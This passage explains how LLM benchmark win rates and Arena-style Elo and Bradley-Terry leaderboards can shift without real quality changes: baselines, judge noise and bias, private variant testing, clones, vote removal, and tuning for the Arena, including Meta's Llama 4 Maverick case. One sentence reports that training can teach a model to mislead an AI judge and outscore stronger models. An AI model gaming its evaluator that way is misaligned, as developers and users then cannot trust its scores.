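Researchers use these win rates to decide which training method works best, and developers use them to choose between checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Li and colleagues cite checkpoints from the same run as an example of similar models that a benchmark should be able to tell apart. A misleading baseline can therefore affect which model a developer keeps, even if that baseline was never used in training.

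The right baseline depends on the question. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) evaluated trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0 against either GPT-4 or the model they had started from. Comparison with the starting model shows most directly whether training helped. Win rates against a strong outside model saturate later, but early checkpoints may lose to it nearly every time.

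Strong and weak baselines can also favor different kinds of improvement. In the earlier example, an erratic policy did better than a steady one against a strong baseline and worse against a weak one. If every checkpoint loses to o3 on two thirds of the prompts, turning terrible answers on those prompts into mediocre ones does little to raise the score. Making a few good answers excellent raises it more, though the developer of a customer-service chatbot might well prefer the first improvement.

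If the question is only which of two checkpoints is better, comparing them directly takes fewer prompts and comparisons than using a shared baseline. If one checkpoint would win 55% of direct comparisons, detecting this takes 617 prompts with one comparison on each, assuming no ties. With o3 as a shared baseline, it takes 1,372 prompts with two comparisons on each, or 2,744 comparisons in total. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever there is a natural opponent, such as the existing method that a new one is meant to improve on. For three models, comparing all pairs takes as many comparisons per prompt as comparing each model with an outside baseline. A shared baseline is still useful for comparing results across papers, but only if the papers also use the same judge and prompts.

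Yorke's three identical runs scored 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, so a one-point lead on Arena-Hard is weak evidence that one method is better.

Verdicts on individual prompts are even less stable. When Yorke repeated the test, the verdict (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, verdicts shifted toward the evaluated model on 56 prompts and toward the baseline on 49, so the changes nearly canceled out in the average. They still matter if a developer looks at single prompts to find what a new checkpoint does worse, or uses the verdicts as labels for further training.

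A better baseline can't correct the judge's own biases either. *RLBFF* (2025) notes that when GPT-4.1 judges Arena-Hard 2.0, the top seven models all come from OpenAI, which also made GPT-4.1. Such a bias matters less when comparing two checkpoints of one model, whose styles are similar, than when comparing models from different companies. Training can also teach a model to mislead the judge, and Liu and colleagues found that a small model could outscore much stronger ones this way.

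## Why can Elo-style ratings rise or shift without a change in quality?

A leaderboard built from head-to-head comparisons has no single baseline model. A model's rating can change while the model stays the same, because the rating depends on all the opponents the model has faced, who voted, what they asked, and an arbitrary choice of which level to call 1000.

### The Elo formulas

Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. If players A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

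$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. This is the Bradley-Terry model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of Bradley-Terry score is worth about 174 Elo points. After each game, A's rating becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

where $S_A$ is A's actual score and $K$ sets how far one game can move a rating.

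Suppose A is rated 1200 and B 1000. A's expected score is $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 76%. With $K = 32$, A gains 7.7 points for a win and loses 24.3 for a defeat, while B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A wins 76% of the time, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

The order of games affects Elo ratings because each update starts from the current ratings. If players A and B start with equal ratings, and A wins ten games and then B wins the next ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead. This is reasonable for a chess player, since recent games are better evidence of current form. For a language model that hasn't changed, the gap is noise. A smaller $K$ shrinks the gap but doesn't remove it. With $K = 4$, the default in a copy of the leaderboard's early code on Hugging Face, B would still finish about 4 points ahead.

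*Chatbot Arena* began with sequential Elo ratings. The ratings fluctuated, so for a while its operators shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders to stabilize them. In December 2023 they switched to a Bradley-Terry fit, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. They switched because they had the full history of every match and assumed that most models don't change. That assumption is weaker for models behind a company's API, because the company can change them without notice.

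### Only the gaps mean anything

Leaderboard scores, like reward-model scores, have no natural zero point, so whoever computes them has to choose one, for example by making the coefficients sum to zero. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) multiplies its coefficients by 400 and adds 1000 so that they look like chess ratings, and calls this "a purely cosmetic transformation".

The choice of pin decides what happens to everyone's score when the field changes. Here the average is pinned at 1000, and the gaps between models never change:

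| Model | Original field | Strong model D joins | C retires instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1025 | 1050 |
| B | 1000 | 925 | 950 |
| C | 900 | 825 | – |
| D | – | 1225 | – |

Model A loses 75 points because a better model arrived, and 50 because a worse one left. Fixing model B's rating at 1000 would prevent both shifts. But if B's developer made it 50 points worse without announcing it, every other model would appear to gain 50 points once new votes outweighed the old ones.

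### What chess ratings show about inflation

When two chess players with the same $K$ meet, the winner gains what the loser loses. Games therefore only transfer points, and the total changes mainly when players join or leave. A child who enters at 1000 and improves to 1500 takes 500 points from opponents, so their ratings deflate even though they play as well as ever. If weak players enter at 1500, lose 200 points each and quit, the points they lost stay with the remaining players, whose ratings inflate.

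Federations also adjust ratings directly. In March 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised ratings below 2000 to counter deflation, so a player rated 1500 moved to 1700 without playing a game.

In 1979, Anatoly Karpov was the only active chess player rated above 2700, and by 2012 there were more than 40. Ratings alone can't show whether players improved or ratings inflated. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used chess engines to judge players' moves and found that players with the same rating in different decades played about equally well. That suggests real improvement rather than inflation. There is no equivalent of a chess engine for judging open-ended chatbot answers, so a similar check on a chatbot leaderboard is much harder.

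### When prompts and voters change

The gap between two models can also shift when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose model A leads model B by 100 points on coding prompts and trails by 100 on writing prompts. They tie on an even mix, but if coding grows to 70% of prompts, A wins 55.6% of comparisons and leads by 39 points.

The mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena has changed a lot. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Such shifts are a particular problem for retired models, which collect no votes on the newer prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking, even though every model's abilities stayed fixed.

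Retiring models can also leave two groups with no comparisons between them, and then the votes contain no information about the gap between the groups. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in votes, while 47 were officially listed as retired. They also simulated a sparse set of matches, which ranked several models in the wrong order, but they didn't show that the real leaderboard had split into separate groups.

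The reasons for a rating gap can be hard to tell apart. In 2023, two versions of GPT-4 had ratings of 1201 and 1152, with the older one ahead. *Chatbot Arena* offered three explanations: the users had changed, the older version had never faced newer opponents, or people really did prefer it. The operators brought the older version back, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. That counts against the first two, though it doesn't rule them out.

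### The Arena leaderboard in late 2026

Arena users still vote by entering a prompt, reading answers from two anonymous models and picking one, after which the site reveals the models' names. But some votes now come from people who didn't choose to compare models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into comparisons since March 2026, and these votes have counted since May 12. They involve longer and harder prompts and more coding, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly.

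The new votes also had two biases. Users favored the answer on the left, and they favored models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley-Terry fit.

Style control works in the same way. LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the leaderboard, added stylistic differences between the two answers to the regression:

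$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z$ lists differences in style, such as length, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference affects votes. Adjusting for style can change the ranking without any new votes. For example, if longer answers account for 30 points of a model's 40-point lead, the adjusted lead is 10 points.

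The correction has the same weakness as length control on AlpacaEval. An answer may be longer because it contains more useful information, and the regression can't separate that from padding. In August 2025 Arena found that style had a different effect for answers based on web searches, and made the plain Bradley-Terry fit the default on its search leaderboard.

Since July 2025 Arena has also given less weight to comparisons involving models that appear often. This can correct for uneven numbers of votes, but it can't supply the votes that a retired model never received on this year's prompts. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena's current policy, therefore goes too far in saying that the reweighting keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears.

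Arena now reports uncertainty more clearly by giving each model both a raw rank, based on its score alone, and a rank spread, based on confidence intervals. If a model's interval runs from 1472 to 1488 and only two models have intervals entirely above 1488, its best possible rank is third.

A newer leaderboard, Agent Arena, scores agents partly on what happens during their work instead of on votes alone. Models can shift on it too, as many did in October 2026 when Arena changed how it measures the reliability of command-line use.

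### Picking the best of many variants

A developer can also raise a rating by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the one that rates highest. Suppose ten variants are equally good and each has a measured rating with a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten measurements will be on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, or about 15 points too high. With 27 variants, it will be about 20 points too high.

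A standard error of 10 points is realistic, since it corresponds to about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents and Arena requires at least 1,000 before it lists a model. Fifteen points also matters when many models have similar ratings. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the top model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 56 points, or an average of about 3 points per place.

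Singh and colleagues found that several companies were doing this kind of testing. They identified 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. The researchers disclosed that most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

As a test, they also submitted the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

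LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. (LMArena was the site's name until January 2026.) It correctly points out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. Two copies measured this imprecisely should differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a developer who keeps only the higher score is exploiting this noise.

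LMArena has a stronger case about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. As LMArena notes, the simulated gain depends on how much the variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive.

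New votes dilute the error. If the winner of the ten-variant test had 1,200 votes and then collects 3,600 more, its 15-point advantage falls to about 4. Discarding the test votes would remove the advantage at once. Arena instead labels such scores "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, a rule it introduced in September 2025.

Real differences between variants don't fade. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the standard error is still 10, the best-scoring of ten will appear about 34 points above average, and about 27 of those points will be real. LMArena considers this a benefit because the leaderboard has helped a developer find its best model, but users benefit only if they want what Arena voters want. Testing many variants also favors companies that can afford to build them, although LMArena says any developer may test as many as the site has capacity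 for.

The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena ignored the hidden scores in its initial reply. If a company tests dozens of models and reveals one result, outsiders can't tell whether the developer is consistent or lucky. Arena's current policy still lets companies test several variants privately, but a company that wants a score at launch must confirm in writing that it will release the model it tested.

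### Clones and a handful of votes

Developers can also benefit from luck without private testing. Hays and colleagues prove that a developer with a competitive model can gain by publicly submitting a copy of it, provided there are enough models and votes. Each copy gets its own votes, and therefore another chance at a lucky score. If ten developers each submit one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them submits five copies instead of one, its chance rises to 5 in 14, or about 36%.

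Here the voters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the advantage disappears as votes accumulate. Near-duplicates in reward learning cause a different problem, which arises when judges disagree and persists even with unlimited data.

To estimate how much clones can raise a model's rank, the researchers treated Arena's published scores from January 1, 2026 as true and simulated new votes. Some models rose seven or more places with a single clone. The gains were larger on leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair, such as the one for coding. Rank exaggerates the effect because the models that gained most had closely spaced scores.

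One proposed remedy is to make each developer rank its own models in advance. A model's score then can't exceed the score of any model that its developer ranked above it. Suppose two clones score 1010 and 990. If the developer ranked the luckier one first, the developer's best score is 1010. If it ranked the other first, both clones get 990. That averages 1000, the same as for a single submission. But a developer who ranks two different models in the wrong order lowers the better one's score, so one version of the method ignores the developer's ranking once the votes clearly separate the models.

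Duplicate prompts distort the ranking by giving some questions extra weight. Singh and colleagues found that removing duplicates and near-duplicates would have cut the prompts they received by an average of 20%. Since July 2025, Arena has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes.

When ratings are close, a few votes can also change the ranking. For a model with 3,000 votes against even opponents, about four extra wins raise the rating by one point, so a dozen can move the model up a place. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, searched for the most influential votes and found that removing just 0.003% of all votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Removing the same number at random would rarely matter. The result is more worrying if someone is trying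 to influence the ranking, since users can sometimes recognize a model from its answers. Arena has filtered out users with statistically unusual voting patterns since September 2025.

### Training for the Arena

Developers can also get training data from the leaderboard. A developer that serves its model through its own API sees the prompts users send it, and Arena shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models. Testing more variants brings in more data. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

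They tested what such data is worth by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of the same size. The opponent on Arena-Hard was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

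The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objects that Arena-Hard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about ratings from human voters. The experiment does show that a model can improve greatly on Arena-style prompts without gaining academic knowledge. The improvement may still be useful, because MMLU doesn't test whether a model writes helpful answers. Testing the model on open-ended prompts from another source would have been more informative.

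The best-known case of tuning for the leaderboard is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, an experimental version reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version didn't give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won the experimental version votes. Meta had labeled the entry experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download.

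LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons so that people could see what voters had preferred. In a statement that Willison quotes, it said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added the public version, which ranked about 30 places lower, according to press reports at the time.

The drop shows how much the customization raised the model's rating among Arena's voters, but not how much it hurt performance on other tasks. Measuring that would require running both versions on the same tests of coding, mathematics and factual accuracy, and Meta released only one version.
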